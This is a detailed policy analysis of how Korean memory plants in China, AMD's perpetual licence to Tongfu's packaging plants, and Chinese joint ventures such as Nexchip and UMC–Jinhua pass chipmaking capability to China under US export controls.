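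The US government estimated that the Korean plants could need up to 1,000 individual licences a year, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed by TrendForce. The Commerce Department instead offered an annual licence for each site. The owner lists the types and quantities of equipment it expects to need that year, and American officials review the list. Samsung and SK Hynix received their 2026 licences in the last days of 2025, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC received one for Nanjing, according to a Reuters report relayed by the electronics distributor IBS Electronics.

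Under the old system, a plant could order an eligible tool when it needed one. Now its owner has to forecast a year's needs without knowing whether Washington will renew the licence. On 9 December 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were still waiting for permission for 2027, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). The MATCH Act's proposed exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs would not remove the need for these licences.

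BIS has said since 2025 that it will license what the plants need to keep operating, but not expansion or better technology. This distinction is hard to apply to memory plants, which become less cost-competitive if they don't upgrade. Samsung is converting part of Xi'an from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286, which store more data on the same area of silicon. Samsung says this complies with American rules and adds no capacity. SK Hynix makes 192-layer chips in Dalian and reportedly has approval to go up to 240. *传三星、SK海力士寻求升级中国工厂* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that BIS only repeated its 2025 statement when Reuters asked about these approvals. It is therefore unclear how much of the upgrade equipment Washington has licensed.

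Reports also disagree about the size of Samsung's project. Reuters' sources gave a target of 40,000 wafers a month by December 2027. *Samsung may increase its NAND production to meet AI data center demand* (Shaik, 2026) reports a fivefold increase by November 2027, which Korean newspapers put at 50,000 wafers a month.

American officials have been stricter about tools to fill empty factory space. Solidigm, the SK Hynix subsidiary that runs the Dalian business, wanted more American tools there and argued that the extra revenue would help pay for two NAND plants in New York state, which would cost about $45 billion. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, according to a source in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, maintained that no more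 American tools should go to China to upgrade or expand capacity. The department did not formally refuse the licence, but the delay had the same effect. Reuters reported on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan.

### Engineers who change employers

A memory chip plant needs many engineers who can diagnose and correct drift in its machines. A plant in Xi'an has to hire most of them in China and train them, and US export controls largely allow this.

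The upgrade in Xi'an gives local engineers a chance to learn from Korean ones. *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises Korean press reports that Samsung began sending production engineers there from its plants in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in November 2026. The article puts the yield, the share of chips that work, in the low 90 percent range for the 286-layer generation, up from just over 80 percent for the previous one. The Korean engineers know which changes raised the yield, and their colleagues in Xi'an will presumably learn some of this as they bring the new lines into production.

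An engineer who then joined YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, would help more with running a difficult process at high volume with few defects than with stacking more layers. YMTC probably doesn't need help with stacking, because it already makes 294-layer chips in small numbers, while Xi'an's main product still has about 200 layers. Some of the engineer's experience would not transfer, because the settings for a Lam etching machine do not work unchanged on a Chinese one. But knowing which defects to look for, and at which step they tend to arise, would still save time.

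Wuxi may be the more sensitive plant for AI. An engineer who left it for CXMT would be moving from one DRAM maker to another, and CXMT is trying to make HBM. But Wuxi, like the other Korean plants in China, concentrates on more mature products, so its engineers may have little direct experience with HBM.

This spillover is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. In the best-known case in Xi'an, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive in 2023 with using stolen Samsung data to try to build a copy of the company's chip plant in the city. The project failed for lack of funding. The case suggests that people considered the knowledge very valuable, but it is poor evidence about engineers who lawfully change jobs. To measure the effect of those lawful moves, a researcher would need employment histories for the plants' former staff and would have to compare those staff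 with engineers who reached YMTC or CXMT by other routes.

### Chinese tools on trial

The best-documented link between these plants and Chinese suppliers involves AMEC. In August 2026, three unnamed people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC's etching tools for their Chinese plants (*Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*, 2026). Two of them said the tests had begun about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them bring in American tools. Samsung said it had not tested or considered testing AMEC's tools for its China plant, and SK Hynix declined to comment. According to the sources, the tests had not led to any decision on wider use.

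Etching NAND is demanding because the tool has to cut deep, narrow holes through hundreds of layers, and a hole that bends or narrows on the way down ruins the cells along it. Samsung plans to order more etching tools for Xi'an by the end of 2026, according to 赵 in *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地*, so a newly approved supplier would have orders to bid for.

The sources told Reuters that the companies see Chinese tools as a backup for maintaining and upgrading existing lines. The companies fear that Washington might restrict new purchases as well as the servicing and replacement of machines already in the plants. Price could also favour Chinese tools, which the research firm TechInsights estimates can cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable foreign ones.

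Approval from either of the two leading Korean memory makers would help AMEC sell to other cautious buyers, and could matter most if AMEC tried to sell abroad. It would probably do less for AMEC's technical skill or its business inside China, because AMEC would have large customers to learn from even without the Korean trials. YMTC already uses its machines, and SMIC has bought at least 800 of them, according to a Taiwanese report that TrendForce cites. TSMC also uses AMEC tools, though not necessarily at its Nanjing plant.

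That same summer, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly looking for alternatives to Mattson's equipment, which seems to suggest the opposite. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) describes a wider effort that covers materials and components as well as tools.

The two sets of reports are consistent if the companies are planning separately for different plants. Washington could object to Chinese equipment on their most advanced lines, while their plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could lose access to American equipment. Reuters found it unclear whether either company would use Chinese tools in its Korean plants, where security and trade-secret protection are further obstacles. AMEC could therefore gain a customer in Dalian but still be unable to sell to that customer's most advanced factories.

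### Suppliers that open next door

A chip plant uses large amounts of very pure gases and chemicals, and it sends machine parts out for cleaning and repair. Many of its suppliers need to be nearby. A gas company may build a separation unit beside the plant and pipe nitrogen in, while a cleaning firm that returns parts the next day lets the plant keep fewer spares. Once a supplier has paid for its equipment and trained its staff, it has a strong incentive to look for more customers.

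Chinese officials and media expected Samsung's plant in Xi'an to draw other firms to the city. In 2019 the city's newspaper, Xi'an Daily, predicted that the plant's second phase would employ more than a thousand people and attract a group of supporting electronics firms, according to 凤凰网. This forecast, made in a city that wanted the investment, does not establish how many firms came or whom they supplied.

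A supplier in Wuxi could serve both foreign and Chinese fabs, because SK Hynix and Hua Hong both have plants there. Suppose a chemical company opens in the city to supply SK Hynix and has to reduce the metal particles in its acid to pass the qualification tests. It could then offer the purer acid to Hua Hong, which would get a better input without dealing with SK Hynix, even though SK Hynix's orders had paid for much of the improvement. A Korean or Japanese supplier with a plant in Wuxi could pass on the same benefit as a Chinese one. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly asked suppliers to avoid selling the same products to Chinese chipmakers, which would prevent some of these sales.

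The benefit is smaller when Chinese fabs have other sources of supply. Hua Hong could buy acid from a supplier in another city or import it, and Chinese fabs are now large enough customers to attract suppliers themselves. A foreign plant probably matters most when it arrives early, before local demand can support a specialised supplier. If so, China has already gained much of the benefit from the plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, and closing them now would not reverse it.

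### Whether to keep the plants modern

Supporters of supplying the plants argue that Chinese memory makers will take whatever business the Korean companies lose. Omdia figures cited by 권 show that YMTC's share of China's NAND market rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. YMTC overtook Samsung despite being on the Entity List. 金融界's account of the Reuters report attributes part of YMTC's gain to regulatory trouble that limited what the Korean companies could do with their plants.

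The figures only partly support that explanation. YMTC gained 10.5 percentage points, while Samsung and SK Hynix together lost 5.5. The other five points must have come from other suppliers, whose losses had nothing to do with tool licences for Xi'an and Dalian. YMTC has also improved its products, and Chinese buyers have good reason to prefer a supplier that Washington cannot order to stop selling to them.

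A sudden cut-off would do more damage than the gradual tightening so far. Samsung and SK Hynix would struggle to replace a third or more of their NAND output quickly, at a time when AI data centres are short of storage. TrendForce expects demand for NAND in data-centre drives to grow by 84 percent in 2026 and 55 percent in 2027, according to 凤凰网. After a cut-off, YMTC could sell more chips at higher prices and spend the proceeds on new production lines, while American data-centre operators would also pay more.

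The opposing case is that each upgrade brings newer processes into China, along with engineers who know how to run them, and that local staff and suppliers then learn to work to a higher standard. This is a reasonable argument against filling the empty space in Dalian, since a larger and more advanced plant would train more people and place more orders. But it rests mostly on inference, because although published figures show YMTC's market share rising, nobody has shown how much of its skill came from the foreign plants.

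Cutting the plants off from American tools could help Chinese toolmakers, the opposite of what the controls intend. If the Korean companies can count on American etching machines, they have little reason to spend two years testing AMEC's. According to Reuters' sources, uncertainty about American supplies gave them that reason. A policy that reliably licensed repairs and replacements but refused new capacity would remove much of the incentive to qualify Chinese tools, and would limit how many more engineers and suppliers the plants train. The terms of the annual licences resemble this policy, but approval may not arrive until the last days of the year, so the owners still have a reason to keep AMEC as a backup.

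## Technology licences that outlast the rules

Samsung and SK Hynix have to ask Washington every year for permission to bring American tools into their Chinese plants, so American officials can change the terms each time. A technology licence, by contrast, is a private contract in which one company lets another use its technology. If it has no end date, it can stay in force long after governments decide that the technology is sensitive.

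### What a licensee gets

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing and only in the countries that granted it. A patent licence protects a company from lawsuits, but its engineers learn little from it because patents are already public. A know-how licence gives the company the ability to do the work. It covers things the owner has kept secret, such as process recipes, drawings and test procedures, and often comes with training.

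For example, AMD has a patent on a way to reduce gaps in the thin layer of indium, a soft metal, that carries heat from a processor chip to its lid. Gaps make the chip run hot. A packaging company could read the patent and still ruin many processors while working out the right heating time and temperature for a particular package, which AMD's process engineers would already know. A company that had those settings but no patent rights could make good processors, but it would risk a lawsuit wherever AMD held the patent.

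Ending a licence also has different effects for patents and know-how. A patent owner can ask a court to block the former licensee's sales. An owner of know-how can demand its documents back, but the licensee's engineers will remember what they learned, and it is hard to prove that they are still using it.

How long a licence lasts depends on a few clauses. The contract sets a duration, which may be five years or forever, and states whether the owner can revoke the rights early. A survival clause keeps the rights in force after the rest of the agreement ends. Without one, a company could lose a "perpetual" licence if the parties cancelled the contract containing it.

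Other clauses can restrict the technology to a named factory or to certain customers' products, or forbid sublicensing so that the licensee cannot pass the rights to a sister company. The contract also needs to cover improvements. If a Chinese licensee finds a way to halve the defects in a licensed process, it can patent that improvement and charge the owner for using it, unless the contract gives the owner rights to it.

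### AMD's sale of two plants to Tongfu

AMD used to package and test its processors in its own plants in Suzhou and Penang. It had sold control of its wafer fabs in 2008 and wanted to concentrate on designing chips, so in October 2015 it agreed to sell 85 percent of both plants to Tongfu Microelectronics, then called Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics. The sale closed on 29 April 2016 for about $371 million, of which AMD expected to keep about $320 million after taxes and expenses, according to its *Form 8-K* (2016). About 1,700 employees and the management team went with the plants, as AMD (2015) had announced.

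A Chinese state fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, supplied about $278 million of the $378 million invested, or 74 percent. Tongfu explained the arrangement to China's securities regulator in 通富微电's *关于《中国证监会行政许可项目审查一次反馈意见通知书》（[163440]号）之反馈意见回复（修订稿）* (2016) (通富微电 is Tongfu's Chinese name). Tongfu put $100 million into a holding company, and the fund put in nearly $98 million. That company invested the combined sum in a second holding company, which received another $180 million from the fund and bought the plants. Tongfu still had control because it held just over half of the first company, which held just over half of the second.

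The fund later exchanged its holdings for about 181 million new shares in Tongfu. The shares were issued at 10.61 yuan each, or about 1.9 billion yuan in total, and began trading in January 2018, according to 通富微电's *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易之实施情况暨新增股份上市报告书* (2018).

AMD filed the sale agreement with the US securities regulator but not the technology licence, so outsiders must rely on the two companies' summaries. AMD called the licence non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable in its *Form 8-K* (2015). According to 通富微电, it covers the patents, copyrights and trade secrets in the technology AMD was using at the two plants on 29 April 2016. It therefore provides know-how as well as protection from lawsuits, although the staff who moved with the plants already had much of that know-how.

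Tongfu's reply to the regulator also describes a separate licence for AMD's trademarks, with much stricter terms than the technology licence.

| Term | Technology licence | Trademark licence |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Perpetual | While the shareholder agreements are in force |
| If AMD's stake falls below 5 percent | Rights continue | Licence ends immediately |
| If control of a plant changes without AMD's approval | Rights continue | AMD can end the licence with 30 days' notice |
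| Permitted use | Only for business at the Suzhou and Penang plants | Only in connection with the plants' business |
| Sublicensing | Limited right | None |
| Fee | None | None |

AMD can terminate the technology agreement if a plant seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach within ten days of notice. Even then, the plant keeps the rights it has already received. AMD could still sue over use of its patents at other sites, which the licence does not cover.

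The clause on improvements favours the plants. They can improve AMD's technology for their own use, and AMD gets a permanent licence to any improvements they make during the agreement's five-year term. But AMD disclosed that the plants need not reveal the technology behind an improvement. AMD can therefore use the same method without being sued, but it has to work out the method itself.

Strictly, the two plant companies hold the licence, although Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes Tongfu as the holder. Tongfu's other factories in China have no right to use AMD's patents under it, but an engineer who moves from Suzhou to one of them will still take some skills along. The licence may also cover a factory at Batu Kawan, elsewhere in Penang state, which the Penang company announced in 2022 at a cost of 2 billion ringgit ($454 million). That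 depends on how the contract defines the Penang facility, and the companies have not published the definition.

### The missing American review

According to Wilcox, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that examines foreign takeovers for security risks, did not review the sale. He says the sale counted as a routine restructuring by a company giving up its factories. The AMD filing he cites mentions only "certain government approvals", not the committee. A simpler explanation may be that the panel deals with American businesses, and both plants were in Asia.

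Packaging also seemed less important then. BIS did not begin restricting the packaging of advanced chips by unapproved companies until 2025. Wilcox points out that no Chinese packaging firm is on the approved list, and that the Penang plant cannot join it because its parent company is Chinese. This makes it harder for the plants to win orders for the most advanced chips, but it does not stop them from using AMD's methods on other work.

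### Work for other customers

Tongfu always meant the plants to serve companies other than AMD. In December 2016, eight months after the sale, it told the regulator that the Penang plant was making products in volume for the American chip designer Broadcom, and that Suzhou was starting to do so for ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Samsung and several others were at the trial-sample or price-quote stage. Tongfu forecast that customers other than AMD would provide 32 percent of the plants' revenue by 2021, up from less than 1 percent in the second half of 2016. It also said the plants would use the licensed technology to serve both AMD and other customers.

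Tongfu probably uses some AMD methods on other companies' chips, but no known public filing shows a particular method being used this way. Its 2016 list of products made with the licensed patents contains only AMD products, and Wilcox found no later filing that documents wider use. But packaging companies have little reason to publish such details, and it would be odd for a plant to keep separate methods for AMD and Broadcom.

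Those customers are harder to identify. Wilcox reports that in a passage of its 2016 reply about the former AMD plants, Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, as an important customer. Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI chips. This is weak evidence either way, since the company might refuse to discuss any customer.

AMD remains by far Tongfu's largest customer. Tongfu Microelectronics (2026) said in its reply to a March 2026 stock exchange inquiry that AMD accounted for more than half of its sales in every period the inquiry covered. Tongfu has also told investors that it does 80 percent of AMD's packaging and testing, as Li reported for the Chinese news service JW Insights.

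AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that AMD bought $1.2 billion in goods and services from companies it partly owns in the first half of 2026, up from $1.0 billion a year earlier. Most of this was for packaging and testing. AMD does not name the companies in its note on these purchases, but the Tongfu plants presumably account for most of the spending. AMD had also lent one of the companies $100 million, due for repayment in October 2026.

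### How much the 2016 methods help today

All the products on Tongfu's 2016 list use flip-chip packages, in which the chip sits face down on a small circuit board called a substrate and connects to it through tiny solder bumps. Packaging an AI processor adds a harder step. The packager usually places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a substrate, before mounting the assembly on a substrate.

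Wilcox argues that AMD's methods are the foundation for advanced packaging, and that a company must first master substrate work. The argument is convincing for the second step. A large AI package gives off more heat than an ordinary processor and bends more when heated, and many of the licensed patents deal with heat, bending or the resin that fills the gap under the chip. But a company would not learn from them how to make an interposer or place chips on one. Of the 61 core patents on Tongfu's list, only one falls under through-silicon vias, the vertical connections used to stack chips.

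The patents are also old. AMD filed 40 of the 61 more than 20 years ago, so those should normally have expired, letting any company use the inventions without a licence. The rest should expire by 2033. Trade secrets have no fixed expiry date, but methods for packaging 2016 processors lose value as packages change.

Tongfu has since developed its own technology. SemiWiki's *TongFu Microelectronics is investing in hybrid bonding intellectual property* describes Tongfu's patents on joining wafers directly, stacking memory and other advanced methods. These methods go well beyond the packages on the 2016 list, though experience at the former AMD plants may have helped Tongfu's engineers develop them.

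The plants have probably gained more know-how from AMD's later orders than from the frozen licence. AMD sent them more work after the sale to help them reach a profit target, and between May and November 2016 the plants packaged 55 percent more chips than in the same months of 2015. AMD also gave them ten products not listed in the original contract. Each new product brings its own problems with heat, bending and testing, which the plants have to solve before they can deliver. In 2024 Tongfu said that its long-term agreement with AMD also covered AI accelerators, according to SemiMedia (2024).

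It is less clear how much of the advanced work Tongfu does. Liang reported in 2023, in *China-based Tongfu Microelectronics underpins AMD's new MI300 APU*, that the company had a role in AMD's MI300 AI chip. Wilcox says TSMC packaged the MI300X, a version of that chip, using its own advanced process. They could both be right if TSMC joined the chips together and Tongfu did later assembly or testing.

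Tongfu may be getting a smaller part of the AI business, judging from AMD's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD's revenue was 50 percent higher than a year earlier and its data-centre revenue had more than doubled, but its purchases from the part-owned companies rose by only 12 percent. Higher chip prices could explain some of the gap. Another possible explanation is that most of the growth came from chips that need packaging Tongfu cannot yet provide.

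The licence therefore probably helped Tongfu most in the early years. It let Tongfu run two experienced flip-chip plants from 2016 without having to develop the methods itself or license them from another company. In a statement released by AMD at the closing, Tongfu's chairman said the deal would raise the company's flip-chip technology to "a world-class level". This is weak evidence, since a chairman would be expected to praise a large purchase, and there is no good estimate of how long Tongfu would have needed to reach that level alone.

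### The processor licence to Hygon

AMD made another deal in China in 2016, licensing the design of its first Zen processors for about $293 million plus royalties through joint ventures with the Chinese company Hygon and its partners. Hygon used the design to produce server processors closely related to AMD's own.

In June 2019 BIS added Hygon and the ventures to the Entity List. AMD stopped its technical support and did not license its later Zen designs to them. BIS could block further transfers, but it had no practical way to take back the knowledge Hygon had already gained. Hygon had the first design, and its engineers had learned how to adapt it. The company kept selling processors and developed newer ones.

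The cut-off still mattered, because processor designs age quickly. AMD has released several generations since 2019, and Hygon has had to make improvements without AMD's help. It is difficult to divide the credit for Hygon's later chips between the original design and its engineers' work.

Tongfu's plants also have a licence to technology from 2016, but AMD still sends them new products. Tongfu was not on any US export-control list when Wilcox wrote in April 2026. If BIS listed it, the plants would keep the licensed technology but could lose AMD's new products. AMD would suffer too because, in Wilcox's view, no other supplier could take over such a large volume of its main processors.

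### Xperi's patents, YMTC and Samsung

In some licences, the legal rights matter much more than the know-how. Hybrid bonding joins two chips or wafers directly, copper to copper and insulator to insulator, without solder. The memory maker YMTC makes its memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then bonds the two. Xperi, an American company now called Adeia, acquired an early version of hybrid bonding in 2015 and has licensed it to several chipmakers, including YMTC.

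If YMTC received the licence before it could make hybrid-bonded chips, Xperi might have helped it learn how. *YMTC’s Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025), by the French patent-analysis firm KnowMade, dates YMTC's first use of hybrid bonding in NAND to 2018 or 2019 and places the licence in "the early stages of its business". But Xperi announced the licence as Xperi Holding Corporation, a name it adopted in June 2020, so the announcement came after YMTC's first hybrid-bonded products. The companies could have had an earlier, unannounced agreement, but there is no public sign of one.

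This makes it unlikely that YMTC learned the basic process from the licence. Xperi announced access to "a foundational portfolio of semiconductor intellectual property" and did not mention training or engineering support. YMTC probably wanted protection from lawsuits as its output grew, since KnowMade dates the company's mass production to around 2021. That protection is valuable to a company that hopes to export, because patent owners can ask a foreign court or customs authority to block its products.

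Xperi's announcement covers YMTC's 3D NAND but does not show that YMTC can use the patents for other products. This could matter for AI because KnowMade expects memory makers to use hybrid bonding in HBM with more than 20 layers. To export such memory, a Chinese company might need further rights from Adeia or other patent owners.

YMTC has since built a large patent portfolio of its own. KnowMade counted 119 hybrid-bonding patent publications by YMTC between 2017 and January 2024, compared with 83 by Samsung and 11 by SK Hynix up to the end of 2023. These totals do not measure how useful each patent is. YMTC filed most of its patents on manufacturing methods only in China. They could affect a plant there, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, but would not stop Samsung from using the same methods in South Korea.

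Even so, Samsung reportedly decided that it needed YMTC's permission. TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Patent from China’s YMTC* (2025) relayed a ZDNet report that Samsung would use YMTC's technology in its tenth-generation NAND, which would have about 420 to 430 layers. Samsung had been stacking the cells above their control circuits on a single wafer. With more than 400 layers, the pressure on those circuits makes the chip less reliable, and putting them on a separate wafer avoids the problem. By May, according to TrendForce's *China’s YMTC Dominates Hybrid Bonding Patents, Pressuring South Korean Memory Giants* (2025), Samsung had reportedly signed a licence because YMTC's patents were hard to avoid. SK Hynix was reportedly negotiating too.

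In this deal, China's YMTC licenses technology to South Korea's Samsung. Samsung may pay royalties or may have offered YMTC the use of some of its own patents in return, but the reports give no payment terms. Royalties would give YMTC, which is on the Entity List, money for research and new production lines, while access to Samsung's patents would reduce its legal risk. Samsung would also have a reason to avoid a patent fight with YMTC, because it needs YMTC's permission to use the technology. American export controls do not stop such a deal because they do not cover patent rights.

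### Contract terms that could limit later harm

Companies can write licences that are easier to end or restrict, as AMD did with its trademarks. AMD also gave its directors on the plants' boards a veto over strategic alliances with its direct competitors, according to 通富微电. AMD was able to negotiate limits where its own business was at stake, but the published terms contain no similar limit on packaging chips for a Chinese military supplier. AMD had little commercial reason to worry about that risk in 2016.

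An expiry date is the simplest protection. If AMD's licence had lasted ten years, it would have expired in April 2026, and AMD could have asked for restrictions on customers before renewing it. But a buyer would have paid less than $371 million for plants that might lose their right to operate after ten years. It would also have hesitated to buy new machines in the eighth or ninth year, when AMD needed them for its latest processors. And expiry has much less effect on know-how than on patents.

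A contract could also end the licence if BIS puts the licensee on the Entity List. The clause would have to cover the licensee's parent companies too, because BIS has suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms. Otherwise the plants could keep their rights even if Tongfu were listed. The buyer would demand a lower price for taking on a political risk it cannot control. The clause could also hurt AMD as the licensor, because if the plants suddenly lost the right to use its methods, they would have to stop packaging its processors.

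Limits on customers are more precise. AMD could have let the plants work for Broadcom but barred them from using its technology for companies on the Entity List or for military users. The cost would depend on how many orders the plants had to refuse. AMD agreed to pay them a service fee of their standard costs plus 17.5 percent, so AMD might have to pay more if fewer customers shared the cost of buildings and machines. A limit based only on the customer's name would miss orders placed through another design firm, which is how Huawei got TSMC to make its Ascend chips.

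To enforce such limits, the licensor needs a right to audit which customers' chips the plants handle. Those customers would object if AMD, which competes with some of them, could see their orders. An independent auditor could keep the details confidential and report only breaches, but someone would have to pay for the inspections and give the auditor access to production records. If the auditor found a breach, AMD would still have to enforce the contract, and under the actual licence the plants would keep their rights even after AMD terminated the agreement.

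A licensor of fast-changing technology can deliver it in stages and decide before each stage whether to continue. AMD could refuse Hygon the later Zen designs because it had not delivered them. Staged delivery reduces the licensor's upfront income, and the licensee may choose a competitor that offers everything at once. American law already restricts technology licensing by chipmakers that accept certain federal subsidies, but other companies have to weigh these drawbacks for themselves.

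## Joint ventures, joint development and contract manufacturing

Joint ventures, joint development projects and manufacturing contracts involve more contact between firms than technology licensing does, because people from both firms work on the same chips, often for years. The Chinese partner can both learn and earn money from this work. How much it learns depends largely on which firm provides the manufacturing process and whose staff run it.

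### What the Chinese partner learns

In a joint venture, two firms set up a company and share its costs and profits. In chipmaking, the foreign firm usually contributes a process and some experienced engineers, while the Chinese firm contributes money, land and most of the staff. AMD and Tongfu's jointly owned packaging plants are one example. The staff learn the process by running it, and the Chinese parent can transfer them to its own factories unless the contract forbids it. If the plant were wholly foreign-owned, a rival would have to hire its staff away.

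In joint development, engineers from both firms work on a process or product that neither has finished, and the contract divides the rights to the results. The engineers may learn more than a plant's operators do, because they also see which experiments failed. For example, the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) agreed with the Chinese company Innoscience to develop gallium nitride power chips, partly for AI data centres. The agreement also lets each company use the other's factories, ST's in Europe and Innoscience's in China.

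A foreign firm can also order chips from a Chinese fab. Normally the fab uses its own manufacturing process and the customer designs the chip to suit it. The fab earns money, and a demanding customer will tell it which chips failed and help find out why. The fab learns more if the customer brings its own process.

A Chinese designer that orders from a foreign fab learns how to design for an advanced process but not how to run one. The fab gives it design rules, which set how narrow and how close together the features on a chip may be, and models of how the transistors will behave. Huawei's engineers gained years of this design experience as TSMC customers. They could still use much of it after 2020, although they had to redesign their chips for SMIC's process.

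### Why foreign firms take a partner

China has long offered foreign companies access to its market in return for technology. Prescott (2015) writes in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* that technology transfer was an explicit part of the offer when Deng Xiaoping opened the country to foreign investment in the 1980s. When it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, China promised to stop requiring technology transfer. Prescott argues that the practice continued informally and is hard to police, because the negotiations are secret and a company that complains may lose its access. Every major foreign carmaker in China still operated through 50-50 joint ventures when Prescott wrote.

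The Congressional Research Service says that China requires firms in strategic sectors, including semiconductors, to use a partner with government ties. This cannot be true of every chip plant, since Samsung in Xi'an and TSMC in Nanjing have no such partner. Chinese officials probably have less leverage over a company whose technology they badly want and cannot get elsewhere. They can also use money instead of a formal requirement. A chip plant costs billions of dollars, and a city that pays for most of it can ask for most of the shares. Chinese regulators also have leverage through the conditions they attach to mergers.

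### Powerchip and Nexchip

Powerchip, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, supplied technology for Nexchip, as the company is now called, which was founded in May 2015 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. The city supplied much of the money. Powerchip planned a fab running 150-, 110- and 90-nanometre processes, with a city-owned investment company as its partner, according to eeNews Europe's *PowerChip plans Chinese fab for display, sensor ICs*. The fab would make driver chips, which control the pixels in a display, as well as image sensors and logic chips.

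A Powerchip spokesman said the company would probably take less than 10 percent of the shares and would "provide the technology for chip manufacturing", according to a report carried by Customs Today. He said much of Powerchip's revenue already came from China. Powerchip's chairman said its plants in Taiwan, which could handle 100,000 wafers a month, could not keep up with demand and that the 12.8 billion yuan ($1.89 billion) plant in Hefei would help, the Taipei Times (2017) reported.

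Nexchip was due to begin mass production at the end of 2017. By October 2023 it was China's leading contract maker of display driver chips, according to DIGITIMES. It was making chips in volume at 150 to 90 nanometres and had begun trial production at 55. The 150-to-90-nanometre range matches what Powerchip had planned to bring to Hefei, which is good evidence that Nexchip got its starting processes from Powerchip. Nexchip may have developed the 55-nanometre process alone or with continued help from Powerchip.

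By then Nexchip could also pay for much of its own research. Shen reports in *Nexchip approved to list on Shanghai STAR* that the company won approval in 2022 to list its shares in Shanghai and raise 9.5 billion yuan, partly to develop more advanced processes and buy equipment. Powerchip, which had wanted more capacity, had helped create a competitor in driver chips, its own main business.

China gained another company able to make chips finer than 90 nanometres on a large scale. The process was not new to the country, because SMIC was already making such chips in 2015. Hefei could have tried to build such a company by hiring engineers from SMIC or Taiwan, but it would have had to assemble a working process from what they knew. Powerchip's help probably saved years, though there is no way to say how many. The direct benefit to AI was small, because driver chips do not train or run AI models.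 The longer-term benefit depends on what Nexchip's engineers go on to do, and a 55-nanometre process is still far behind those used for AI processors.

### UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, founded in February 2016 and funded entirely by the government, wanted to make DRAM, the memory used to build HBM. It hired UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop the technology. Under the agreement, Jinhua would pay for the work, UMC would hand over the results for mass production, and both companies would share the technology. This account comes from the American indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018).

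UMC made logic chips for other companies and did not make DRAM, so it hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* describes what happened next, which UMC later admitted. One of the three led UMC's negotiations with Jinhua, and the other two brought confidential Micron information with them. When UMC's IT department found some of it on a work computer, the lead negotiator approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, so that staff could keep using the material undetected. One engineer used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules for the new memory. The lead negotiator later became president of Jinhua and ran its memory plant.

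UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. Wccftech reported that a Taiwanese district court also convicted three UMC employees and fined the company. UMC then settled with Micron for a single payment of undisclosed size, according to Tom's Hardware's *UMC Settles Technology Theft Legal Battle With Micron*.

In February 2024, after a non-jury trial, a federal judge in San Francisco found Jinhua not guilty. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that the company misappropriated Micron data allegedly received through UMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Micron had already settled its own dispute with Jinhua, it told Tom's Hardware.

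UMC's guilty plea and Jinhua's acquittal are compatible. The plea establishes that UMC's team used stolen information while working on the Jinhua contract, but not that Jinhua knew this or received the information. Jinhua could still have learned from UMC despite the acquittal, since UMC could have passed on plenty of DRAM know-how that its engineers had developed themselves or lawfully retained from earlier jobs.

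Jinhua is known to have gained a president who had run a DRAM business and whatever UMC's team had transferred by 2018. It also had a factory complex worth about $6 billion, paid for with Chinese money. BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2018, more than five years before the verdict, cutting it off from American tools before it was known to have produced anything in volume. The listing probably limited Jinhua's gains more than the prosecution did. Prosecutors had a trade-secret case only because UMC's team stole from Micron. If UMC had developed the same memory honestly in Taiwan, that law would not have applied, and Jinhua could have received a more complete process.

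### STMicroelectronics' two arrangements

ST has chosen to make more of its chips in China for Chinese customers. An executive said in 2024 that ST intended to be "the most Chinese of the non-Chinese MCU vendors", according to Clarke's *ST tips Hua Hong deal to support ‘China-for-China’ strategy*. An MCU, or microcontroller, is a small chip that runs a device such as a pump or an air conditioner. ST orders these from Hua Hong, which owns the fab in Wuxi. ST also formed a joint venture in Chongqing with the Chinese company Sanan for power chips made of silicon carbide, a material that handles high voltages well and is popular in electric cars.

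| | Hua Hong, Wuxi | Sanan venture, Chongqing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the fab | Hua Hong | Sanan 51 percent, ST 49 percent |
| Product | 40-nanometre microcontrollers | Silicon carbide power chips |
| What ST supplies | Process, chip designs, masks and test routines | Process and part of the capital |
| What the Chinese partner supplies | Fab and staff | Silicon carbide wafers and part of the capital |
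| Buyer of the chips | ST | ST |

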